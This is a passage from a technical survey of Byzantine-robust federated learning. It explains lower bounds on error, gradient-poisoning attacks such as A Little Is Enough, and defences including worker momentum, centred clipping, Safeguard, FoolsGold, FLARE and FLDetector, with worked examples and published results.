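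Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no rule of a certain broad class can avoid such a floor on every problem. The class contains every rule whose result stays the same when someone shuffles the client labels separately in each round. Let $f$ be the loss, $f^\star$ its lowest possible value and $w^t$ the model after $t$ rounds. For any rule in the class, there is a training problem on which

$$\mathbb{E}[f(w^t)] - f^\star \;\ge\; c_0\,\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

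where $c_0$ is a positive constant. The noise level $\sigma$ is defined by the requirement that an honest gradient's expected squared distance from the true gradient is at most $\sigma^2$. The number $\mu$ describes the curvature of the loss. The problem is $\mu$-strongly convex, which means that the loss has a single lowest point $w^\star$ and rises from it at least as fast as $\frac{\mu}{2}\|w-w^\star\|^2$. The number of rounds does not appear on the right-hand side, so longer training cannot remove the error.

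The size of the floor depends on how much bias the noise can hide. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) puts this bias at the order of $\sigma\sqrt\delta$ per round. Training stalls where the true gradient is about as large as the bias. On a quadratic loss with curvature $\mu$, a gradient of size $b$ corresponds to an excess loss of $b^2/(2\mu)$, so setting $b=\sigma\sqrt\delta$ gives a floor of $\delta\sigma^2/(2\mu)$. A flatter loss has a higher floor because the same bias displaces the model further.

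The theorem requires $\delta n \ge 4(1+\log t)$, where $n$ is the number of clients and $\delta n$ is the number of malicious ones. For 1,000 rounds, this means at least 32 malicious clients, or 160 clients in total at $\delta = 0.2$. Ten times as many rounds require about nine more malicious clients. With the 20 malicious clients in the example above, the theorem covers only the first 54 rounds.

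The proof constructs two problems that look the same to the server but have different solutions.

1. In the first problem, every client is honest. The loss is $\frac{\mu}{2}w^2 - Gw$ with $G = \sigma\sqrt{\delta/6}$, so the optimum is at $G/\mu$. A client usually computes the gradient $\mu w$, but with probability $\delta/6$ it computes a much lower value, $\mu w - \sigma/\sqrt{\delta/6}$. These rare values bring the average to the true gradient, $\mu w - G$.
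2. In the second problem, the loss is $\frac{\mu}{2}w^2$, with its optimum at 0, and every honest client computes exactly $\mu w$. In each round, malicious clients send as many of the low values as chance would have produced in the first problem.

The condition on $\delta n$ ensures that, with probability at least one half, every round has enough malicious clients to do this. The server then receives the same collection of values in both problems. A rule that ignores labels must return the same model for both, so its error on at least one of them is of order $\mu(G/\mu)^2 = \delta\sigma^2/(6\mu)$.

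A server could soon tell the two problems apart by using the labels to count low values per client. With 120 clients and $\delta = 0.2$, about four low values arrive per round. In the first problem, all 120 clients send them, each about once every 30 rounds. In the second, only the 24 malicious clients send them, each about once every six rounds.

The theorem covers the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and every other rule without memory, since client labels carry no information within a single round. It also covers some rules with memory, such as the temporal check of Li and colleagues, which uses only the aggregates of whole rounds. Shuffling the clients does not change those aggregates. A defence falls outside the theorem only if it uses what individual clients sent in earlier rounds, as worker momentum does.

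### Attacks on image classifiers

The theorem covers strongly convex losses, which neural networks do not have, so evidence about neural networks has to come from experiments. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients and batches of 32 images. The malicious clients used the attack from *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), which shifts the average while staying within the normal variation of honest gradients. Every rule that did not use client histories was significantly less accurate than plain averaging with no attacker. These rules included Karimireddy and colleagues' own, centred clipping, which limits how far each update can lie from the previous round's aggregate.

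The paper plots these accuracies without giving the numbers. Its main text lists five of the 25 clients as malicious for this attack, but its appendix lists eleven. The appendix also gives a shift of about 1.06 standard deviations, which matches its formula for eleven malicious clients, whereas five would give only 0.25. The malicious fraction was therefore probably 44 per cent, close to the limit of what any of these rules can tolerate.

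Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, four of them malicious, and compared a shift of 0.3 standard deviations with cruder attacks. The table shows the final accuracy in per cent. Training on the honest gradients alone reached 91.7, and guessing would give 10. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates.

| Rule | False labels | Outdated gradients | Reversed gradients | Shift of 0.3 standard deviations |
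|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 83.1 | 74.4 | 59.7 | 22.0 |
| Krum | 83.2 | 61.8 | 57.0 | 21.5 |
| Krum, three malicious clients | 83.5 | 79.3 | 70.9 | 22.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 31.9 | 29.4 | 22.0 | 21.4 |

For Krum and the geometric median, the small shift was by far the most damaging of these attacks. Four malicious clients out of ten are more than Krum's guarantee allows, but Krum did hardly better with three. The coordinate-wise median did badly against every attack, so its last figure is weak evidence that small shifts are especially damaging.

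Krum fails here because malicious updates are closer to the honest updates than the honest updates are to each other. Two honest updates are both noisy, so the expected squared distance between them is 2 per parameter, in units of the noise variance. A malicious update that lies 0.3 standard deviations from the true gradient in every parameter has no noise of its own, so its expected squared distance to an honest update is only $1 + 0.3^2 = 1.09$ per parameter. Krum selects the update with the closest neighbours, which is usually a malicious one.

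### A floor does not ruin every task

The theorem proves only that each rule fails on at least one problem. Even on the problem in the proof, the model may be good enough. With $\delta = 0.2$ and $\sigma = \mu = 1$, the two optima are only 0.18 apart. The table above shows that a rule without memory can keep most of its accuracy when clients merely train on false labels.

The result has lasted within its scope. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) still cites it as the formal proof that a better aggregation rule is not enough by itself.

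### Larger batches

A server can also lower the floor without keeping any history. If each honest client averages its gradient over $B$ independent examples, the variance falls from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2/B$ and the floor falls by the same factor, which leaves less noise to mask malicious updates.

The drawback is the amount of computation. Dorfman and colleagues calculate that training for $T$ rounds needs batches of order $T$, so each client computes on the order of $T^2$ gradients. For 1,000 rounds, that is around a million gradients per client, compared with a thousand if each batch holds one example. The batches must be this large because the error bound for convex problems contains the average bias, which is of order $\sigma\sqrt{\delta/B}$, while the other terms can shrink like $1/\sqrt T$. The bias shrinks as fast only if the batch size $B$ grows like $T$. The bound for non-convex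 problems contains the squared bias instead, so batches of order $\sqrt T$ seem to be enough there to match a bound of order $1/\sqrt T$ on the squared gradient, though this would still take far more computation than ordinary training.

If the total number of gradients is fixed, larger batches mean fewer updates to the model. Yang, Shi and Li (2023), in *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, show that the best batch size under this constraint rises with the fraction of malicious clients. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with eight clients, using 160 passes through the data in every run. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent for the coordinate-wise median. The last row is for inner-product manipulation, an attack in which malicious updates point against the true gradient.

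| Batch size per client | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No malicious clients | 92.3 | 91.8 | 90.4 | 89.8 | 87.3 | 84.1 |
| Three malicious, *A Little Is Enough* | 33.1 | 55.7 | 66.4 | 82.5 | 83.3 | 80.9 |
| Three malicious, inner-product manipulation | 84.0 | 84.3 | 84.0 | 83.5 | 79.2 | 78.8 |

Against *A Little Is Enough*, a batch size of 512 recovered 50 percentage points of accuracy, but it lowered accuracy by five points when there was no attack. Larger batches did not help against the other attack. Yang and colleagues recovered part of the lost accuracy by having the server fix the length of each step and take only its direction from the aggregate. This change raised the best result against *A Little Is Enough* from 83.3 to 86.0 per cent.

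Clients in these runs sent running averages of their gradients, with a momentum of 0.9, so the figures describe a defence with memory. They show that when batches are small, moderate averaging over time can leave enough noise for the attack to work.

Federated learning limits this remedy further. A phone with a few hundred examples cannot supply a thousand independent ones for each batch. With non-IID data, honest clients' updates also differ from one another however large the batches are, and these differences can mask malicious updates.

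### The same malicious clients throughout

The argument for using history assumes that the malicious clients are the same in every round. In the proof, labels help because the low values keep coming from the same 24 clients. If different clients could be malicious in each round, the low values would be scattered across the grid, as they are when everyone is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that the lower bound would then apply to every algorithm, with or without memory.

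They accept that a malicious participant may pose as someone else or as several clients at once, and suggest that the server register all participants in advance, perhaps with some form of identification. Registration stops a participant from returning under a new name, but it does not stop an attacker from taking over a registered client that was previously honest.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that rules without memory offer a stronger guarantee in theory, because they assume a limit only on how many clients are malicious in a round, not on which ones. But this guarantee is of little use if a shift of 0.3 standard deviations can defeat the rule, so they suggest that robust training may require both history and fixed identities.

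## Comparing clients on their accumulated history

If the same clients are malicious throughout training, their small manipulations add up over the rounds, and a defence can distinguish them from noise. Worker momentum, the simplest defence that uses this, has each client accumulate its own updates.

### Worker momentum

In Karimireddy and colleagues' version, every client's running average starts at zero. In each round, an honest client updates its average with its new gradient, $m_k \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,g_k + \beta\, m_k$, and sends it to the server, while malicious clients can send anything. The server then applies an aggregation rule $R$, such as the median, and subtracts a multiple of the output from the model, $w \leftarrow w - \eta\, R(m_1,\dots,m_n)$.

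Averaging over time largely cancels an honest client's noise, which changes direction from round to round, but it does not cancel a constant push. After enough rounds, the variance of the noise in the average is $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$ times that of a single gradient. With $\beta = 0.99$, this factor is about 0.005, so the standard deviation of the honest values falls from 1 to about 0.07.

In the earlier example, 80 honest clients have a true gradient of 0.1 and 20 malicious clients send −0.9. If the gradient stays constant, the honest averages with momentum cluster around 0.1 with a spread of 0.07, and the malicious value lies 14 spreads below them. The median of all 100 values is about 0.08 and the trimmed mean about 0.07, whereas both were close to −0.2 without momentum. The plain average is still −0.10, because momentum does not reduce a constant push. It only makes the push easier to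 detect, so the server still needs a robust rule to remove it.

The malicious clients could respond by staying within one spread of the honest averages. Their shift would then have to shrink from 1 to 0.07, and they could move the plain average by at most 0.014 instead of 0.2.

Malicious clients separate from honest ones gradually. If the malicious clients send what a running average of −0.9 would give, they are one spread from the honest clients in the first round, five after 25 rounds and almost ten after 100.

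A larger $\beta$ removes more noise, but it also gives more weight to gradients that clients computed on older versions of the model. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore tie the momentum to the step size $\eta$, setting $1-\beta = 8L\eta$ in their proof, where $L$ limits how fast the gradient changes as the model moves. With small steps, the model stays close to where the old gradients were computed, so they remain nearly correct. According to Dorfman and colleagues, the momentum then averages mainly over the last $\sqrt T$ or so of $T$ training rounds, which is about 100 rounds out of 10,000, ignoring constants.

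Momentum should also reduce the median's error when there is no attacker. When honest clients send +1 or −1 with equal probability, the median of single gradients is always +1 or −1. Running averages of these values lie close to 0, the true mean, and so does their median. More generally, the median of a distribution is never more than one standard deviation from its mean, so a smaller spread puts a tighter bound on the error.

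### Centred clipping and the rate of convergence

Karimireddy and colleagues combine momentum with their own aggregation rule, centred clipping. The server starts from a reference point $v$, normally the aggregate of the previous round, and computes

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (m_i - v)\,\min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\|m_i - v\|}\Big).$$

The server leaves a vector unchanged if it lies within distance $\tau$ of the reference point $v$. If a vector $m_i$ is further away, the server shortens the difference $m_i - v$ to length $\tau$, which preserves the direction of the difference but limits the vector's influence. If every vector lies within the radius, the result is the plain average. In the imbalanced MNIST runs without attackers, the imbalance did not affect centred clipping, whereas the median and Krum learned only two of the ten digits.

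Suppose $\tau = 0.2$ in the running example. Each malicious value of −0.9 then counts as if it were only 0.2 below the reference point. The 20 malicious clients therefore pull the result down by $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, and the honest clients pull it up by $0.8 \times (0.1 - v)$. The two balance at $v = 0.05$, which is half the true gradient but has the right sign. Without momentum, the server would need a radius of about 1 to leave most honest gradients unclipped, and clipping would then barely change the malicious ones.

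The proof for centred clipping covers malicious fractions up to 10 per cent. If the expected squared distance between honest vectors is at most $\rho^2$, the expected squared error after $l$ clipping steps is at most

$$3\,(9.7\,\delta)^l\, \mathbb{E}\|v_0 - \bar x\|^2 + 4000\,\delta\rho^2,$$

where $v_0$ is the starting point and $\bar x$ the average of the honest vectors. The first term comes from a poor starting point, and the previous aggregate is usually a good one, so a single step per round is often enough. The constant of 4,000 makes the second term useless as a numerical guarantee. Karimireddy and colleagues state that they did not try to optimise it.

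With momentum and a rule whose error vanishes when no client is malicious, they prove that training converges at the rate

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \mathbb{E}\|\nabla f(w^{t-1})\|^2 \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\Big(\frac1n+\delta\Big)},$$

where the sign $\lesssim$ hides constants and smaller terms. The left-hand side is the average squared gradient over all rounds. The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as training goes on, which the lower bound rules out for any method that ignores client labels. The result also holds for non-convex losses such as those of neural networks, although a small gradient does not guarantee a good model there.

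The $\delta$ term reflects the effect of the malicious clients. With 100 clients, the bracket is 0.01 if none are malicious and 0.21 if 20 are, so the same bound requires 21 times as many rounds in the second case. Adding honest and malicious clients in the same proportion hardly helps, because the bracket cannot fall below 0.20. A refined form of momentum that corrects for outdated gradients improves the dependence on time from $T^{-1/2}$ to $T^{-2/3}$.

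### Results on CIFAR-10

Karimireddy and colleagues tested five aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, both with and without momentum. Most attacks used five malicious clients, but inner-product manipulation used eleven to make the attack stronger, and *A Little Is Enough* probably used eleven too.

Momentum generally made training faster and more accurate under all five rules, especially against these two attacks. Centred clipping was the best rule in almost every experiment, and against the same two attacks it nearly matched plain averaging with no attacker. The malicious fraction was 20 or 44 per cent of clients, well above the 10 per cent that the clipping proof covers, so the method works where its guarantee does not hold, at least on this task.

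Momentum with $\beta = 0.9$ reduces the spread to 0.23 of its original size, while $\beta = 0.99$ reduces it to 0.07. The clients in Yang and colleagues' small-batch runs used 0.9, which may be one reason why *A Little Is Enough* still did so much damage there.

Karimireddy and colleagues report that the clipping radius needs little tuning, since final accuracy was stable for radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000 in a test without momentum. A radius of 1,000 would presumably leave ordinary gradients unclipped, so accuracy may have been stable partly because the attacks did little damage to a plain average.

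Researchers later found attacks adapted to centred clipping. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) reports that its attack lowered test accuracy in image classification by up to 33 per cent.

### A history that stays with the client

With worker momentum, each vector the server receives already summarises its sender's past, so the server does not have to store client histories or identify who sent each vector. Centred clipping carries over only the previous aggregate from one round to the next. The training system still has to stop one participant from posing as many, but it can do so at registration, without keeping a record of which client sent each update.

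This also makes the method easier to combine with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that gives the server the sum of the clients' vectors but none of the individual ones. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* notes that most defences conflict with such protocols because they rely on inspecting updates, which the server can no longer read. The median and Krum need the individual vectors, but a single step of centred clipping needs only the sum of the clipped differences, so Karimireddy and colleagues describe it as compatible with secure aggregation.

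However, if the server sees only the sum, each client must clip its own vector before the protocol adds it up. A malicious client has an incentive not to, so the system would need a way to verify the length of a hidden vector, such as a cryptographic proof.

Storage moves to the clients, each of which must keep a vector as large as the model between rounds. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*, consider this a disadvantage for small devices that take part only intermittently. Rare participation also weakens the average. If the server samples 1 per cent of clients per round, a client needs about 10,000 rounds to collect 100 gradients, and the model may have changed completely by then.

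### Running totals kept by the server

The server can instead keep the statistics itself and exclude clients whose totals drift away from the rest. Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, developed this approach for convex losses. In their algorithm, ByzantineSGD, each client computes one gradient $g_i^s$ per round $s$, and after $k$ rounds the server has two statistics for each client:

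$$B_i = \frac1k\sum_{s=1}^k g_i^s, \qquad A_i = \frac1k\sum_{s=1}^k \langle g_i^s,\ w^s - w^0\rangle .$$

The first is the client's average gradient. For an honest client, it should be within order $1/\sqrt k$ of the average true gradient, because independent noise cancels at that rate. The server does not know the true gradients, so it derives a reference value from the clients with a median-like rule. It removes any client whose average is too far from this reference.

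A malicious client could pass this test by pushing in opposite directions at different times, so that its errors cancel in the average. The second statistic guards against this by multiplying each gradient by the distance the model has moved from its starting point $w^0$. The convex analysis shows why the two together are enough. If $e^s$ is a client's error in round $s$ and $w^\star$ is the optimum, the harm it does over $k$ rounds depends on

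$$\sum_s \langle e^s, w^s - w^\star\rangle = \sum_s \langle e^s, w^s - w^0\rangle + \Big\langle \sum_s e^s,\ w^0 - w^\star\Big\rangle .$$

The test on $A_i$ limits the first term on the right, and the test on $B_i$ limits the second. Some malicious clients may pass both tests, but they can then do very little damage.

Up to logarithmic factors, ByzantineSGD reaches an excess loss of $\varepsilon$ in about

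$$\frac1\varepsilon + \frac{1}{n\varepsilon^2} + \frac{\delta^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds. Alistarh and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the last two terms by more than such factors. Averaging within each round, by contrast, would take each client on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ gradients, because every round needs a large batch. For an excess loss of 0.01, accumulating across rounds saves a factor of at least 100, constants aside.

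Safeguard (SafeguardSGD in full), by Allen-Zhu and colleagues, extends the idea to non-convex losses. The server keeps a list of trusted clients, which at first includes every client. Each round then proceeds as follows.

1. The server adds each trusted client's gradient to two totals, one for a short window of rounds and one for a long window. Each total restarts from zero when its window ends.
2. For each window, the server looks for a client whose total lies within a threshold $\theta$ of the totals of more than half of all clients. This client's total serves as the reference.
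3. The server removes from the list every client whose total lies more than $2\theta$ from the reference in either window.
4. It moves the model by the plain average of the gradients from clients that were on the list when the round began.

The threshold scales with the square root of the window length because the totals of honest clients spread out at that rate. The factor of 2 protects honest clients even if the reference is malicious. More than half of all clients lie within $\theta$ of the reference, so with an honest majority at least one of them is honest. If the honest totals all lie within $\theta$ of each other, every honest client is within $2\theta$ of the reference.

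In the running example, suppose the windows last 100 and 400 rounds and $\theta$ is six times the square root of the window length. The server then removes clients at a distance of 120 in the short window or 240 in the long one. A malicious client that sends −0.9 falls behind the honest clients by 1 per round. The gap never exceeds 100 in the short window, so the client passes that check, but it reaches 240 in the long window after about 240 rounds, and the server removes the client. A client that deviates by 4 per round crosses the short-window limit after about 30 rounds. A long window is therefore better at finding small biases but slower to find large ones.

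One window is enough to guarantee a small gradient. Allen-Zhu and colleagues use two to prove that training also escapes saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. The totals take less storage than a full record, because there are only two vectors per client however many rounds the windows cover. For 100 clients and a million parameters, that is 200 million numbers.

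Up to logarithmic factors, Safeguard's bound on the squared gradient is of order $\sqrt{(1/n + \delta^2)/T}$. The bound for worker momentum has $\delta$ in place of $\delta^2$. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, $1/n + \delta^2$ is 0.05 and $1/n + \delta$ is 0.21, so Safeguard reaches the same bound in about a quarter as many rounds, ignoring constants.

This advantage comes from a stronger assumption about noise. Alistarh et al. and Allen-Zhu et al. assume that every honest gradient lies within a fixed distance of the true one. If all honest vectors lie within a known radius $\rho$, the server can clip everything to that radius. A fraction $\delta$ of malicious clients can then shift the average by at most $\delta\rho$, which gives a squared error of at most $\delta^2\rho^2$. If only the variance is bounded, an honest client may occasionally send a very large gradient, and clipping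 it introduces another error.

Karimireddy and colleagues object that the stronger assumption is unlikely to hold and excludes even Gaussian noise. Allen-Zhu and colleagues partly anticipated this, noting that their results still hold, up to logarithmic factors, if large deviations are as rare as under a Gaussian distribution. The objection still applies to noise with heavier tails, which is common in language data.

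In experiments by Allen-Zhu and colleagues, Safeguard generally trained faster and reached higher accuracy than earlier defences. The tests included clients that failed temporarily and attacks that the researchers had designed to slow Safeguard down.

### Permanent exclusion and forgiveness

In the version of Safeguard covered by the proof, the server removes clients permanently. With the right thresholds and IID data, the proof guarantees with high probability that the server never removes an honest client. This guarantee does not hold for non-IID data. An honest client with unusual data, such as the hospital with the rare disease, sends gradients that differ from the others' in the same direction every round. Its total therefore drifts away from theirs in proportion to the number of rounds, as a malicious client's does, and the server removes it.

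The practical alternative is to restore the full list whenever a window ends. In the example above, this would readmit the malicious clients every 400 rounds, and the server would take about 240 rounds to remove them again. The average gradient is −0.10 while they take part and 0.1 after their removal, or about −0.02 over the whole window, so the server would still move the parameter slightly in the wrong direction. Lower thresholds would catch the malicious clients sooner but would also remove more honest ones.

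The methods also differ in how much history they use. According to Dorfman and colleagues, ByzantineSGD uses the entire history, Safeguard uses windows of order $T^{5/8}$ rounds, and worker momentum uses about $\sqrt T$ rounds, where $T$ is the total number of training rounds. For 10,000 rounds of training, and ignoring constants, these are 10,000, 316 and 100 rounds. A longer history reveals smaller biases but is a disadvantage when clients switch between honest and malicious behaviour during training.

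Worker momentum never excludes a client, so the server does not need to keep a list of suspects or decide when to clear it. A client that recovers from a fault regains its influence as its old gradients fade from its running average. With $\beta = 0.99$, those gradients still make up 37 per cent of the average after 100 rounds and 5 per cent after 300.

### Similarity as a sign of collusion

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) introduced FoolsGold, which treats very close agreement between clients as a sign of collusion, whereas the methods above treat agreement with the majority as a sign of honesty. FoolsGold targets an attacker who controls many clients, called sybils. It assumes that, because sybils share a goal, their contributions resemble each other more than those of honest clients do.

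The server adds up each client's updates over time and measures the cosine similarity between the totals of every pair of clients, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. It then gives less weight to clients whose totals closely resemble another client's. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) also describes a pardoning mechanism, which reduces the number of honest clients penalised by mistake, and a step that rescales the scores so that the highest equals 1, on the assumption that at least one client is honest.

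FoolsGold does not need the number of sybils as an input, and its paper reports that it works even when sybils outnumber honest clients. In tests, it did better than earlier defences when sybils mixed poisoned data with honest data, when they added noise to their updates, and when they limited how often they sent poisoned updates.

The assumption that honest clients differ from each other is most plausible for non-IID data. With IID data, honest clients share the same true gradient, so their totals become more alike as noise cancels over the rounds, and they increasingly resemble sybils. If the true gradient is 0.1 in each of many parameters and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the similarity between two honest totals is about $k/(k+100)$ after $k$ rounds, or 0.5 after 100 rounds and 0.9 after 900. The comparison also gives the server no reason to suspect a malicious client acting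 alone, because it has no accomplice to resemble.

### Reputation scores

A reputation score turns a client's history into one number, which then determines how much its updates count. The score can fall and recover, so the server does not have to choose between full trust and exclusion. Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, argue that this protects honest clients with unusual data or temporary network problems. Their score has three parts:

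- **Consistency** measures the cosine similarity between a client's update and a running average of its own earlier updates. The score itself changes gradually, with 70 per cent of its previous value carried over each time.
- **Anomaly** measures how far the update lies from the average of the current round, after scaling each parameter by its variance. The score is 1 up to a distance of 2.5 and decreases exponentially beyond it.
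- **Participation** combines how often the client takes part with how steady its response times are.

During training, the server gives more weight to anomaly early on, when honest updates vary widely, and more to consistency later, adjusting the weights of all three parts. Every client starts with a reputation of 0.5. A client whose reputation is above a moving threshold is trusted, one between half the threshold and the threshold has reduced influence, and one below half the threshold is excluded from the round. The server raises the threshold as the model converges and lowers it when it finds many suspicious clients, to avoid filtering out too many updates.

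Reputation increases by 0.05 after a good round and decreases by 0.15 after a suspicious one, so a client needs three good rounds to make up for one bad one. It is unclear how much these changes mattered in practice, because in the published pseudocode the server recalculates reputation from the three parts whenever a client participates, which would overwrite any earlier change.

Younesi and colleagues tested FLARE with 100 clients, ten per round, over 200 rounds. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.2 per cent when 5 per cent of clients were malicious and sent random noise, and 85.1 per cent when 30 per cent did. In the 30 per cent case, accuracy fell to 76.7 per cent when they removed only gradual weighting, 79.4 per cent when they removed only the anomaly score and 80.8 per cent when they removed only the consistency score. The anomaly score, which compares clients within a round, therefore contributed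 slightly more against this attack than the consistency score, which compares each client with its own past.

The results against subtler attacks were much weaker. The table gives the model's final loss and the F1 score for detecting malicious clients, which is 1 if the server flags all of them and nobody else. Younesi and colleagues designed the statistical mimicry attack, in which updates resemble honest ones but contain a small constant drift. The data were non-IID.

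| Attack | F1, MNIST | F1, SVHN | F1, CIFAR-10 | Loss, SVHN | Loss, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.958 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.464 | 1.493 |
| Random noise | 0.939 | 0.885 | 0.784 | 0.511 | 1.499 |
| Malicious in 30% of rounds | 0.916 | 0.889 | 0.787 | 0.476 | 1.500 |
| Statistical mimicry | 0.826 | 0.511 | 0.710 | 1.285 | 1.596 |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 0.863 | 0.226 | 0.293 | 2.156 | 3.847 |

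Under *A Little Is Enough*, the server detected few malicious clients on either CIFAR-10 or SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The CIFAR-10 model's loss was above 2.30, which is worse than giving all ten classes equal probability if the loss is the usual cross-entropy. The paper's text gives the CIFAR-10 loss as close to 1.49 in all cases, which contradicts its table. The F1 scores also need some caution, because the table includes one for runs without an attack, where there are no malicious clients to detect.

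FLARE's weakness against *A Little Is Enough* probably comes from what it scores. A client that pushes in the same direction every round gets a high consistency score because its updates agree with its past ones. Its anomaly score is also high because its updates stay within the spread of the current round. FLARE tracks each client's past behaviour but does not compare accumulated gradients across clients, where a small constant bias becomes visible.

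Loss-trend monitoring, which relies on the losses that clients report, is a simpler reputation scheme. From a client's reported loss $\ell_i^t$, the server computes the relative change since the last round,

$$\Delta_i^t = \frac{|\ell_i^t - \ell_i^{t-1}|}{\ell_i^{t-1} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It flags the client if the change is very large, or if the change is very small while the loss is still high. A flag sets a counter to a fixed number $M$. The counter goes down by one in every round without a new flag, and the client's updates have reduced weight until it reaches zero. Forgiveness is therefore complete after $M$ normal rounds, whatever the client did before.

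*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* reports a final accuracy of 84 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for plain federated averaging. The experiment used only five clients, one of them malicious, and 20 rounds of training on non-IID MNIST data. The malicious client's attack was to report false losses. Plain federated averaging does not use reported losses, so false reports alone could not have reduced its accuracy. The malicious client must have harmed training in some other way that the paper does not describe.

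### When honest clients have different data

The convergence results for worker momentum assume IID data. Averaging over time removes the noise from random batches, but not the differences between clients' datasets. Xu and colleagues note that with non-IID data the running averages of honest clients drift apart, which can weaken or even break the aggregation rule.

In the running example, suppose that the honest clients' true gradients differ, varying around 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With $\beta = 0.99$, the batch noise almost disappears, but the honest averages still have a standard deviation of about 0.5. The malicious value of −0.9 is therefore two standard deviations from the honest mean instead of 14. The median is about −0.06, so the server again moves the parameter in the wrong direction, and neither more rounds nor a larger $\beta$ would correct this. The same effect probably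 contributed to the median's failure on strongly sorted data in the MNIST runs of Wang, Sheng and colleagues, whose clients also used a momentum of 0.99.

Xu and colleagues propose moving the momentum to the server, which combines the clients' ordinary gradients with a robust rule and then averages the results over time. Clients do not have to store anything, and there are no individual averages to drift apart. But this averaging cannot separate a malicious client from an honest one, because the server has already merged their updates. Xu and colleagues prove that server momentum cannot lower the error floor left by the aggregation rule. Shuffling the clients would not change the result, so the lower bound for methods that ignore client labels still applies.

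In their own experiments on CIFAR-10, with IID data, 40 clients and Krum as the aggregation rule, their method reached a peak accuracy of 64 to 68 per cent with 20 per cent of the clients malicious, and trained faster than all the methods they compared it with. Among the other methods, those with momentum on the clients were more resilient than those with ordinary momentum on the server. The attacks in these runs used reversed gradients or false labels, not a small bias hidden in the noise, so the runs do not test the situation in which momentum on the clients should help most.

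## Testing a client against its own past

When honest clients hold different data, comparing them with each other penalizes the unusual ones. A server can avoid this by comparing each client with its own past updates. A hospital that treats many cases of a rare disease may send an update unlike any other, but it trains on the same patients in every round, so its next update should be predictable from its last. FLDetector, FLANDERS and VERT all rely on this regularity. The server predicts each client's update and rejects clients whose updates are far from the prediction.

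This approach could also work when most clients are malicious, because the prediction for one client does not have to depend on what the others send. Wang and colleagues designed VERT for that situation. But in practice, other clients' updates influence the prediction in all three defences.

### How FLDetector predicts a gradient

FLDetector starts from a fact of calculus. If $F_k$ is the loss of client $k$ and the model moves from $w^{t-1}$ to $w^t$, the client's gradient changes by

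$$\nabla F_k(w^t) - \nabla F_k(w^{t-1}) = H_k^t\,(w^t - w^{t-1}).$$

Here $H_k^t$ is the client's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of its loss, averaged along the line between the two models. In one dimension, it is the slope of the gradient. The server already has the change in the model and the client's previous update, so it lacks only the Hessian.

1. It estimates a single Hessian $\hat H^t$ for all clients from recent changes in the global model and in the aggregated updates. It uses L-BFGS, a standard method that multiplies a vector by the estimated matrix without storing the matrix, which would have a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters.
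2. It predicts each client's gradient as $\hat g_k^t = g_k^{t-1} + \hat H^t (w^t - w^{t-1})$.
3. It measures the distance between the prediction and what the client sent, scales the distances so that rounds are comparable, and averages them over a window of past rounds. The result is the client's suspicion score.
4. It groups the clients by score. If the scores fall into clearly separate groups, it treats the group with the higher scores as malicious.

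### Predictable clients can be harmful

A model with one parameter shows what this test can detect. Suppose a client's loss is $\tfrac12 h(w-a)^2$, which is lowest at $w=a$. Its gradient is $h(w-a)$ and its Hessian is $h$. The server estimates the Hessian as 2, so when the model moves from $w=0$ to $w=1$, it predicts that every client's gradient will rise by 2.

| Client | Sends at $w=0$ | Prediction for $w=1$ | Sends at $w=1$ | Error |
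|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, $h=2$, $a=3$ | −6 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Poisoned data, $h=2$, $a=-3$ | 6 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Honest data, gradient reversed | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Poisoned data, gradient multiplied by ten | 60 | 62 | 80 | 18 |
| Honest, $h=4$, $a=3$ | −12 | −10 | −8 | 2 |

The client with poisoned data pulls the model towards −3 instead of 3, yet its error is zero. It trains as instructed, only on the wrong data, so its gradients are as consistent as an honest client's and the test misses it. A constant bias added to honest gradients would also leave the error at zero. The test does catch a client that reverses or enlarges its gradient, because the gradient then changes at the wrong rate as the model moves.

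Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, writing that FLDetector "fundamentally cannot detect data poisoning attacks" in which clients follow the training algorithm. Neil Gong co-wrote both this paper and FLDetector.

The last row of the table shows the opposite mistake. An honest client looks less consistent than the client with poisoned data because its loss curves more steeply than the server estimates. With non-IID data, honest clients can have quite different Hessians, so a single estimate cannot fit them all.

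Noise from random batches also adds to the error. Every comparison includes the noise of two rounds, so if each gradient's noise has a standard deviation of 1, an honest client's typical error is about 1.4. Averaging over a window steadies the scores but delays the response to a client that has just turned malicious.

### Independent tests of FLDetector

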